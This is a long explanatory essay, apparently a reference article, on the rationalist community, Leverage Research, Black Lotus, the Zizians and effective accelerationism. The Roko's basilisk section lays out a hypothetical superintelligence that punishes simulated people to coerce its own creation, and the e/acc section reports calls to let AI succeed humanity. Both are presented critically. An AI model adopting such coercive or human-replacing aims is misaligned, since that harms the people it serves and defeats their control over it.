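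"Taking ideas seriously" means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. A rationalist who hears that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone may calculate that this is equivalent to the certain death of 800 million people and change careers, while most people would carry on as before. "Agency" means pursuing a goal even when that requires doing something unusual or breaking rules. Brennan thinks the two are dangerous together because people know from long experience how ordinary behaviour turns out, but have almost no experience of acting on a new theory.

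They are even more dangerous when combined with distrust of experts. Rationalists often think that universities, governments and the press reason badly, and sometimes they have been right. They took COVID-19 seriously while others were dismissing it, and warned about AI long before most people in the industry did. But someone who knows that the experts are wrong may still do worse than the experts, or may turn to someone who seems to know better. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew several of the troubled groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

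Brennan's remedy is to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that it is acceptable to hurt someone. If an argument needs five independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that later became better known than anything else on the forum. It drew on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He had been developing a theory in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its choice. If two agents can predict each other well enough, each can respond to what the other would do, even if they never communicate and one of them does not exist yet. Roko's reasoning went roughly like this:

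1. A benevolent superintelligence would save many lives, so the earlier someone builds it, the better.
2. It would therefore want people in the past to have done all they could to help build it.
3. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do.
4. If they predict that it will punish those who knew this and did not help, some of them will help more.
5. So it has a reason to carry out such punishments, perhaps on simulated copies of people who have died.
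6. Someone who has never thought of the threat can't respond to it, so there is no reason to punish them. Anyone who has read this far has lost that protection.

The last step gave the argument its name, after the legendary reptile that kills with a look.

Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for about five years. He later explained that he had never accepted the argument. He was appalled that the poster would publish an idea while believing it harmed anyone who heard it, and he worried that somebody might find a version that worked. The post had also distressed some readers. But the ban made it look as though the community's founder believed in the threat, and it kept members from posting rebuttals where newcomers would find them.

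The argument has good rebuttals. By the time the AI exists, everyone has already helped or failed to, so punishing them achieves nothing. The threat therefore makes sense only as a policy that people foresee. Let *p* be the share of people aware of the threat who would give in to it, *B* the good that each of them does by helping, and *H* the harm of punishing each person who refuses. The policy is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. If nobody gives in, *p* is zero and the AI would be torturing people for no benefit, so refusing to give in removes the reason for the threat.

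Step 3 is weak too. A superintelligence might predict a person accurately, but a person can't predict a superintelligence in enough detail for its decision to depend on what they foresee. There is also no reason to single out this machine, since another possible machine might punish people who did help. Philosophers raise the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. They point out that many possible gods would punish belief in the wrong one.

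Most members rejected the argument. In the 2016 survey, 72 per cent of the 1,469 people who answered said it was incorrect, and another 23 per cent accepted its structure but thought its conclusions did not apply. Only 5 per cent accepted it outright, and some of them said they didn't know what it was. About a fifth had felt anxious about it at some point, and 25 people had worried for a week or longer.

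Critics had also suggested that Yudkowsky's institute profited from fear of the basilisk. People who had worried about it were about twice as likely to have donated to the institute, but the survey's analyst pointed out that anyone capable of worrying about this argument was probably already worried about AI.

The basilisk story appealed to outsiders because it had a god, a hell and a forbidden text. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Elon Musk met the musician Grimes after both had made the same joke about it. In its account of how they met, the New York Times still calls the basilisk "a Rationalist belief", which the survey contradicts. Members knew the story had hurt their image. One respondent in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* complained that it supplied "a sort of 'Rational Devil'" to go with a superintelligent messiah.

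### Is the community a cult?

Greg Epstein, the Harvard chaplain who compares the technology industry to a religion, cited the billions of dollars at stake and the group's eccentric vision and asked The New York Times, "how much more cult-y does it have to be?" But money and eccentricity are poor evidence of a cult, since large pension funds have plenty of money and many hobby clubs are eccentric. The charge is stronger when it concerns how members live.

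Rationalists do revere a founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They meet weekly to study his essays, and a researcher who spent a summer at Lighthaven remembered a locked door with a sign that read "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office". They have a private vocabulary, with terms like "ugh fields" and "inferential distance". Many believe that humanity's survival may depend on people like them, which can make any sacrifice look small. In the Bay Area, some of them find their housing, jobs, friends and partners among the same few hundred people.

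Yet the community as a whole makes few demands. In the 2024 survey the median respondent spent ten minutes a day on LessWrong. Two-thirds had never been to a meetup, 82 per cent had never donated to Lightcone, and 87 per cent had never dated anyone they met through the community. Such people can leave simply by no longer visiting the site. The survey is less informative about the inner circle in Berkeley, and provides no information about those who left unhappy. Leaving is much harder for someone who would lose their home and salary as well as their friends. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people in the same organisation can have very different experiences, largely because some feel secure enough to object or leave and others don't.

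Members also disagree with Yudkowsky in public. Han read one of his recent posts, about 7,700 words long, and found that the top commenter thought a single paragraph summarised most of it and doubted that the rest justified the length. Han concludes that the community is turning into a "fandom", with Scott Alexander as the father figure whose approval everyone wants. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from running the community since Benton House, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages isolation. The basilisk affair showed that he had real power over the forum in 2010, but he used it to suppress an idea that might have frightened people into giving him money.

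As early as December 2007, Yudkowsky argued in "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. People naturally divide the world into insiders and outsiders, whether or not their cause is good. He thought it was a mistake to ask whether a group was a cult, yes or no, like sorting engines into perfect and wasteful ones instead of measuring how much energy each wastes.

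The essay is good evidence that Yudkowsky did not set out to found a cult, but it doesn't show that his readers heeded it. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought that the Sequences supplied the raw material for one, and perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs have formed within the community, including Leverage Research and the Zizians. Brennan thinks that many newcomers want a trustworthy authority to perfect them and assign them a part in saving the world. Yudkowsky refuses to play that role, which leaves it open to others. Campbell's idea of a cultic milieu fits the rationalists better than the word "cult" does, because most of them belong to a loose, argumentative subculture from which a few much more demanding groups have recruited.

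### Ties to effective altruism and the AI companies

Many rationalists are also effective altruists. The two movements share donors, above all Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks focused on AI. Many effective altruists became concerned with AI through longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a small reduction in its probability seems to outweigh most other good deeds.

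The community's links to AI companies began before most people had heard of the companies. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, a British AI company, to the investor Peter Thiel, who helped fund it. Google bought DeepMind less than four years later for $650 million. The New York Times names Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the people whom rationalist ideas have influenced. A summer programme at Lighthaven trains researchers in AI safety, and senior staff at companies such as Anthropic often choose who gets in. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who attended, considers it a more important way into the field than academia.

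In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money when the subject was far from respectable, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The credit was backhanded, because by then Yudkowsky wanted the companies to stop. But he had also given ambitious people a reason to build superintelligence by warning that it would be overwhelmingly powerful. Altman had an interest in crediting a fierce critic, though the DeepMind introduction supports part of what he wrote.

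Through such ties, a small subculture helped shape what the founders of a large industry expected, and it still supplies some of their staff, but the ties aren't evidence that rationalists control the companies. Most of the industry leaders whom rationalists influenced don't call themselves rationalists, often because the name attracts ridicule. In November 2023, OpenAI board members with links to rationalism and effective altruism removed Altman, saying they could not trust him to build AI for the benefit of humanity. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

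## Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Three of the small groups that grew up around the rationalists became notorious. Leverage Research was an independent organisation whose staff tried to explain the human mind, and some of them ended up fighting one another with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert, whose leader gained a great deal of control over its members. The Zizians are a loose circle of vegan anarchists whom the authorities link to six violent deaths.

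Brennan compared the three groups in 2025 after interviewing ten people with ties to these and similar groups. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. People who distrust outsiders agreed to talk because of these relationships, but the relationships also make Brennan an interested party. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't check their stories.

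### How Leverage came to believe in demons

Leverage wanted a unified theory of psychology. Its early attempt, Connection Theory, purported to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. In "charting", a researcher diagrammed one person's mental processes and the links between them, which was supposed to help that person resolve their problems. In "belief reporting", someone set a firm intention to tell the truth, then said what they "really" believed.

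People acted on the results, even though a sincere report could be wrong and a session offered nothing outside the person's own head to check it against. Someone who reported that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship, even if they were only irritated that afternoon. Brennan thinks that trying to live by such a simplified model of the mind could itself damage people's mental health.

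The demons arrived gradually:

1. Researchers noticed that Connection Theory did not fully explain the mind, so they explored other approaches, such as bodywork, which treats the mind through the body.
2. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through microexpressions (fleeting movements of the face) and other signals that people don't consciously notice.
3. They called these processes "demons", as a metaphor.
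4. Over time, many became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious.

The second step is somewhat plausible, since most people have caught a bad mood from someone else. But the demon metaphor implied intent, which made it easier to suspect a colleague of sending one. In many of the research groups, people had to work around one another's beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to collect the groceries. These beliefs then became mixed up with existing quarrels, and Leverage split into factions.

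Interviewees who had been at Leverage insisted that no single person was to blame. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour "debugging" session, an examination of that person's mind, and then lie awake with panic attacks from her own sessions. The groups within Leverage also differed widely. One that was helping to launch a cryptocurrency called Reserve stayed fairly normal, while even insiders thought the groups doing marathon debugging sessions were more like cults.

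Leverage fits the description of a high-demand group, although some of its hold on people began as kindness or thrift. Researchers lived together to save money and mostly dated and socialised with one another. The organisation provided meals and transport, handled their mail, and looked after them when debugging brought on a crisis. Some who left could barely cope alone. Leverage was also reluctant to fire people, so it moved them from group to group even when the work was harming them or they were harming others. Each group kept its research secret from the rest, so the saner groups couldn't see what was going wrong in the others.

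### Black Lotus and the doctrine of hidden motives

Black Lotus depended much more on one man, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. The camp built a metaphysical system based partly on *Mage: The Ascension*, a tabletop role-playing game. Members hoped its ideas would help them get past social convention and take real control of their lives. Dill supposedly understood the system best, so they gave him a good deal of control over them.

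Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others about it. He held that men make their choices mostly to get sex, and women mostly to get resources for their children. He would dissect outsiders' actions to find the selfish motive, and if an outsider was popular, he would point out, or invent, ways that person was exploiting somebody weaker.

No behaviour could count against this doctrine, because under it a generous act only meant that the motive was better hidden. The doctrine also discredited anyone who might have warned members about Dill. One former member thought the ideology did more damage than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to learn to trust people again.

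Dill's second argument was consequentialist. He persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If those achievements would benefit the world enormously, almost any amount of a follower's time, money or emotional energy was worth devoting to his recovery. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the only evidence for the premise was Dill's opinion of himself and the opinions of people he had already convinced.

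Dill handled objections by choosing who answered them. If a follower complained about him, he would consult several others. If three said he was in the wrong and a fourth took his side, he would send the fourth to talk to the complainant.

Some members have good memories of the camp. One had spent years in a dead-end job before Dill put him in charge of construction. He worked sixteen-hour days running a team of a dozen and discovered that he was good at it. Another still cherishes the camp as it was when Dill was away. If the members were happier without him, then Dill accounts for more of the harm than the wider rationalist community's beliefs do.

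### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, who blogged as "Ziz". The authorities describe her as the group's leader. Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Most of the people involved are young and highly educated, many of them in computing.

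The Zizians' veganism was part of a radical view of animal rights, in which the fate of all sentient life was at stake, not only humanity's. In blog posts, LaSota taught that the brain's two hemispheres can have different values and even different genders. Members believed in "hemispheric sleep", in which one half of the brain sleeps while the other stays awake. Brennan suspects that such practices made them less able to reason.

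The belief that matters most for the violence concerns decision theory. Brennan reports that the Zizians held an obscure version of it under which they should always escalate when threatened. Brennan doesn't spell out the reasoning, but the argument about Roko's basilisk suggests how it might go. Suppose that someone who makes a threat gains *G* if the victim gives in and loses *L* if the victim fights, and that the victim fights with probability *q*. Making the threat benefits them on average only if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If the victim is certain to fight, *q* is 1 and the threat can't benefit the person making it, so a well-informed opponent would never make it.

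This works only if the opponent knows the victim's policy and takes it into account. A police officer who pulls over a car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so the policy deters nobody and the driver still suffers the full consequences of a fight. The formula also leaves out the harm a fight does to the victim and bystanders. Refusing to give in to blackmail is usually much less harmful than attacking the blackmailer, and most of the deterrence comes from the refusal.

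### The six deaths

The group's conflicts with the law began before anyone died. Authorities allege that LaSota faked her death to avoid charges after a 2019 protest in California. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) describes how the life of another member, the mathematician Alexander Leatham, began to unravel after police arrested her at a protest against a nonprofit.

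Prosecutors say that tenants of Curtis Lind, an elderly landlord, attacked him in Vallejo, California, in 2022, and that Leatham impaled him with a sword. Lind drew a gun, killed Emma Borhanian and wounded Leatham. Courthouse News (2025) reported that he survived by getting a neighbour's help.

On 31 December 2022, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter Michelle, a member of the Zizians. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!" Hours earlier, Rita had texted Michelle to apologise for their estrangement and received no reply.

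Lind, by then 82, was killed in Vallejo on 17 January 2025, when he was due to testify about the earlier attack on him. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reports that prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist who had studied at Oxford, of lying in wait and killing Lind to silence him.

On 20 January 2025, David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, stopped a car on a highway in Coventry, Vermont. Prosecutors say the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire. Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed her passenger, Felix Bauckholt, also known as Ophelia.

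News reports often describe the group, accurately, as "linked to six deaths", but two of the six, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were members shot by other people. The charges against members over the other four deaths have not been proven.

### The court cases

Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in western Maryland on 16 February 2025, after a landowner complained about strangers in black living in box trucks near his home. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial.

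| Case | Defendants | Main charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 | Leatham, Suri Dao | Attempted murder of Lind, murder of Borhanian | February 2026: trial postponed several times, Dao's case on hold for competency hearings |
| Killing of the Zajkos | Michelle Zajko | Murder, burglary, conspiracy | June 2026: charged, denies involvement |
| Killing of Lind, 2025 | Snyder | Murder, with a possible death sentence | Pleaded not guilty in March 2025, awaiting trial in February 2026 |
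| Killing of Maland | Youngblut | Murder; prosecutors seek the death penalty | Pleaded not guilty; in September 2026 the judge set a hearing for 23 November |
| Vermont gun purchase | Michelle Zajko | Lying to a gun dealer | February 2026: no activity after the complaint |
| Maryland state case | LaSota, Zajko, Blank | Drugs, guns, trespassing | Pending in June 2026 |
| Maryland federal case | LaSota | Possessing a gun as a fugitive | November 2026: LaSota to represent herself |

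Dao and Leatham face a murder charge over Borhanian's death. Lind shot her, but prosecutors hold the two defendants responsible for the attack that led to the shooting. Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty.

The Pennsylvania prosecution took three and a half years to begin. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, believes Zajko did not act alone. He said that if she didn't pull the trigger herself, she was certainly aligned with whoever did. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also conceded the investigation had produced no "smoking gun". Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

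In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the traffic stop. They say officers had been watching the pair since 14 January, after a hotel worker grew worried about their black tactical clothing (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). They also argue that a federal agent ordered Maland to find a pretext for stopping the car. That would cast doubt on the officers' candour, but it would not settle who fired first. At a hearing on 28 September 2026, the first in more than a year, the judge said she would supervise the exchange of evidence herself (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

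LaSota's federal case concerns only a gun, and none of the charges in the table is for killing anyone. CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) quoted her lawyer telling the court in March 2026 that she might be unable to understand the proceedings, while she asked to represent herself. She was allowed to represent herself on 12 November, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

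### Brennan's explanation

Brennan thinks these groups went wrong partly because members had the rationalist habit of "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything that follows from a belief. A person can hold a strange theory of the mind for years without hurting anyone, but the theory becomes dangerous when they use it to decide whom to love or what a colleague is secretly doing to them.

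The stakes made this worse, because many rationalists expect AGI soon and think it will probably cause human extinction without a heroic effort to prevent it. An ordinary career can look pointless by comparison. Yet few people have the skills for technical AI safety research or AI policy work, and those drawn to the Sequences because their lives were in trouble are less likely to have them. Some drift between small grants and badly run charities. Others conclude that only their depression or procrastination keeps them from saving the world, and will try almost anything to fix it.

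Members of these groups talk about themselves. When Brennan asked interviewees what a normal day in their group had been like, one described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you would betray your comrades. Brennan thinks that five hours of such talk can make any conflict seem profoundly important and impossible to solve. A group that analyses its own members can go on being wrong indefinitely because, unlike a group that is building something, it may never find out whether its ideas work.

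High stakes can also make people lose their sense of proportion. Someone who knew the Zizians told Brennan that when every action has great meaning, people exaggerate small matters and start to see enormous ones as ordinary. For example, a gunfight with the police may feel no more unusual to them than an argument about the dishes.

Most of us check whether an idea is reasonable by seeing how those around us react, and people lose that check when they are isolated in a group that already believes the idea. Several interviewees said the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for months. The rest of the community sometimes contributed to the isolation. Leverage staff had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer parties.

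Benton House is Brennan's best evidence that the shared beliefs were not enough to cause harm. Mike Blume, who lived there, was as vulnerable as many of the people the worst groups recruited, and he sincerely believed in the cause, getting out of bed for the sake of the lightcone. The people around him helped him turn that belief into practical skills, and he became less depressed.

The comparison with Benton House has limits. The house did not share Connection Theory, Dill's cynicism or the Zizians' rule about escalation, so it can't show that those doctrines were harmless. The interviewees also knew how each group had turned out, which may have affected their memories. And long, miserable conversations may be a symptom of a group that is already failing, because people who are frightened of each other have a lot to discuss.

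### Did the beliefs do it, or the coercion?

Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary. They think the control comes from threats, lack of sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader, and that the doctrine serves as an excuse. Most of Brennan's interviewees made a point of rejecting this view. They agreed that isolation had made things worse, but said the beliefs were the main problem.

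The Zizians are Brennan's main example, because they had argued coherently for their decision theory long before the violence. Brennan also points to Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, so sleep deprivation is unlikely to explain her influence on him.

But Brennan is much more confident that belief caused the violence than the evidence allows. Brennan admits that the Zizians have no former members and that anything the article says about their internal life is speculative, but still calls the evidence for this claim unequivocal. Brennan also treats the violence as established, though the courts have yet to decide who did what. Little contact with LaSota doesn't rule out pressure from somebody else in the group. If prosecutors are right that Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying, many criminals have had the same motive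 without any interest in decision theory. And reading the blog can't have been enough to make someone violent, since it was public and only a handful of people are accused of violence.

The interviewees' own explanations also warrant some caution. Rationalists pride themselves on acting from reasons, and it is easier to say "I followed an argument too far" than "I was afraid of him". But the interviewees were there, and it would be hard to explain why Leverage staff feared demons in particular without considering what members thought they were doing.

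Belief and coercion are hard to separate at Black Lotus and Leverage, the two groups whose former members could be asked about their experiences. At Black Lotus, Dill's doctrine taught people to distrust outsiders, which isolated them more thoroughly than physical confinement would have. At Leverage, belief reporting let trainers override what people said about their own feelings. The academics' account seems closer to the truth for Black Lotus, since the camp did well when Dill was absent. Leverage better supports Brennan's account, because the harm there spread among people who mostly believed they were helping one another.

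### The missing base rate

The title of Brennan's article asks why there are so many rationalist cults, which assumes there are many. One interviewee doubted this and suggested that rationalists' dysfunction is just more interesting than other people's. Abuse, rape and murder happen elsewhere too, but a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more attention. Brennan accepts that this may be right.

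Working out what share of close-knit rationalist groups are harmful would require a count of all such groups, including the uneventful ones that nobody writes about. Brennan doesn't give that total, or a comparable rate for churches, start-ups or political communes.

Any comparison would also have to account for who joins. Brennan reports that most members of the troubled groups were in a precarious position, with mental illness, past abuse or no job, in a region with very high rents. Transgender people were especially common among them, which Brennan attributes to families often cutting them off, so that a group that accepts them can feel like a refuge. A community that attracts many people with nowhere else to go might produce more abusive groups whatever it believed. The Bay Area also has a long tradition, unconnected to the rationalists, of intense groups devoted to exploring the mind,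 such as the Esalen Institute.

So the evidence doesn't show that rationalism is unusually dangerous. It is better suited to comparing groups within the community, where it supports the modest conclusion that groups with a task in the outside world did better than those that focused mainly on themselves.

### What Brennan recommends

Brennan's advice to someone thinking of joining such a group is mostly practical:

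- Be wary if a relationship or group consists mainly of talk about psychology and social dynamics, and much warier if the talk lasts for hours, is stressful and concerns the members' own feelings.
- Do things that can visibly succeed or fail, and test beliefs against reality.
- Keep several circles of friends, including some people who aren't rationalists.
- Get work, housing and therapy from different places.
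- Before accepting what everyone in the group believes, check the argument or ask someone whom nobody in the group introduced.
- Think twice about a high-demand group if you have nowhere else to go.

These precautions make sense whether belief or coercion does more harm. Someone with a separate landlord and a friend outside the group can leave a bully, and can also find out that their theory sounds mad. But the last piece of advice is hardest to follow for the people who need it most, because someone with no money and no family to return to may not have a safer offer.

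For that reason Brennan also says the wider community should be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and stop treating people without one as though their lives were pointless. Brennan advises friends of someone in a troubled group to stay in touch and have normal conversations, without attacking the group or forcing the person to defend it. Brennan also suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person should not do even with a very good argument for doing them, such as murder.

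## Effective accelerationism

While rationalists and effective altruists were warning about AI, a rival movement formed online to speed up its development. In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"). The name mocked effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos later admitted his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative message. By the end of 2023 his admirers included the investor Marc Andreessen, and officials in Washington were worrying about the movement's influence.

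Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Early in the COVID pandemic, he and a handful of other pseudonymous users began talking late at night on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat service. Many worked for big technology companies and found the work stifling. Verdon's best-known co-founder in the movement posts as Bayeslord. Verdon left his job after three years, moved back in with his parents and borrowed money to start a company. In Roose's *The Automation Race*, a newspaper column from December 2023, Verdon recalls that friends working on powerful technologies got depressed because everyone told them they were bad. He wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

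Forbes revealed his identity that month, against his will. By then he was running Extropic, a start-up that had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He therefore had a financial reason, as well as a principled one, to want faster AI development.

### From thermodynamics to "technocapital"

The founders wrote down their reasoning in July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs roughly as follows:

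1. Physics favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Life does this well, and it does it better by making copies of itself. Intelligence helps living things find more energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Markets direct resources to the most useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. No regulator can model anything so complicated, and regulation suppresses the variety that the system needs in order to adapt.
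5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along to its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

Technocapital means technology and markets driving each other's growth. The idea comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote that capitalism and AI would together escape human control. He later lost favour by endorsing far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism. Effective accelerationists see slowing AI down as the real danger. Verdon and Bayeslord warn that trying to keep civilisation in its present state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

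The first step claims more than the physics supports. The founders cite the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation" and a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which in simplified form is:

chance of a process running forwards ÷ chance of it running backwards = *e*^(*S*/*k*)

Here *S* is the entropy the process produces and *k* is a constant. The ratio grows exponentially with *S*, which is probably where the founders get their claim that the universe "exponentially favors" certain futures. But the formula compares a process with its reversal, so it explains why a burnt forest doesn't turn back into trees but doesn't predict whether the forest will burn. England's proposal that some systems driven by outside energy come to absorb it better is more interesting, but it is not a law that ranks every possible future.

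Their case for variety has a similar problem. It relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they summarise as the claim that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Fitness here means success at leaving descendants, so a faster rise in it isn't necessarily good. For example, bacteria in a hospital adapt faster to antibiotics when they vary more.

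### From what nature does to what people should do

Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that statements about what is the case don't by themselves establish what ought to be. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. His biology may be accurate, but it doesn't justify leaving her untreated.

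The founders introduce a value without ever arguing for it. The *Notes* first describes matter as converting energy into entropy, but by the end it describes civilisation as converting energy into "utility". Entropy and utility are very different, since burning down a library produces far more entropy than reading the books but is much less useful.

Another defence is that resistance is pointless. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes an early e/acc manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapital "cannot be stopped". But if nothing can stop it, there is no need for a movement against people who want AI to slow down. If they are a threat, the process can be stopped, and whether to stop it has to be decided on other grounds. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that talk of inevitability subordinates human dignity to technology.

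The argument is better without the physics. New technologies have made most people much richer and healthier, officials often misjudge what an invention will do, and competing firms try out more ideas than any planner could. The Extropians said much the same about spontaneous order. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that this would leave twenty-first-century technology to an eighteenth-century economic system. Trial and error also has limits, because companies can learn from a bad product that ruins a competitor, but nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that killed everyone. The economic case for acceleration therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is, which thermodynamics doesn't help to estimate.

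### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Marc Andreessen co-created one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), reached far more people than the founders' notes. It argues that technology is the main source of human progress, that free markets are the best way to develop it, and that together they form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upwards without end. It lists Based Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints".

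The essay also lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. He complains of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names that include existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, trust and safety, risk management and the precautionary principle. Andreessen groups people who fear human extinction with people who moderate abusive posts as parts of one campaign, though many of them have little in common. 404 Media called the opponent he describes a straw man, because most people who want limits on some technologies favour technology in general.

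His boldest claim is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that when someone dies whom a blocked AI would have saved, the death "is a form of murder". The first half could well be true. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. But a delay may also save lives by giving researchers time to make the technology safer. Suppose a year's delay causes *D* deaths and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by *r*. If *N* people are alive, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, when *rN* is greater than *D*.

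If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, at the rate of 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky once cited in favour of haste. That is about 0.7 per cent of the eight billion people alive, so the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Accelerationists mostly think that the risk is already low, and they may doubt that delay would reduce it. Andreessen calls the other side's policy murder, but he needs to defend those two claims.

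### A new internet or a new species

People who put "e/acc" beside their names don't all want the same future. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, describes himself as a moderate Democrat and says the movement wants to create as much "human abundance as possible", in a post that Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes with some amusement. Brennan reads Andreessen as expecting something on the scale of the internet. Enthusiasts like these see AI as a very good tool and expect people to still be around to enjoy it.

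The founders' writings go much further. An early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", according to Religion News Service. In the *Notes*, Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists", who think intelligence must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Some eminent AI scientists outside the movement hold similar views. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it.

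Verdon and Bayeslord defend this by observing that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks" from themselves. That gives us a reason to be glad of what happened, but it would have given the Neanderthals, who died out, little reason to welcome it. The founders also dismiss the worry that our successors might be intelligent but feel nothing, arguing that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, acceleration could extinguish the "light of consciousness" that they want to spread.

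Peter Park, an AI safety researcher, told Roose that e/acc was a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". This description fits the founding texts better than it fits Tan, but it leaves out the founders' repeated statements that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called alignment work valuable "reliability engineering", while adding that he wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose. The two wings can cooperate without agreeing on what AI will eventually become, because both oppose restrictions on it today.

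### How the joke spread

Supporters could join simply by adding "e/acc" to a display name, sharing a meme and mocking "decels" (people who want to decelerate) and "doomers". Engineers who were tired of hearing that their industry harmed the world found the movement cheering. A founder of the software company Notion took an interest, as did Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official. Sam Altman gave the movement publicity without committing himself to it when he jokingly replied to a Beff Jezos post, "you cannot out-accelerate me".

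In November 2023 hundreds of people filled a three-storey San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open". Roose saw a banner that read "Accelerate or Die" and a diagram of a neural network with the motto "Come and Take It". The musician Grimes played a DJ set. Earlier that year she had told the founders to express themselves more carefully, warning that they were "freaking people out" and that powerful people were watching.

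The Free Press described Altman's brief removal from OpenAI later that month as a battle between effective altruism and e/acc. This made e/acc, which had started as a joke eighteen months earlier, sound like one of Silicon Valley's two main factions, though most OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back had reasons that didn't depend on e/acc's theory of entropy.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, interviewed Verdon on his podcast in an episode titled *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Lonsdale and Andreessen later funded a more conventional effort to fight regulation.

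### Leading the Future

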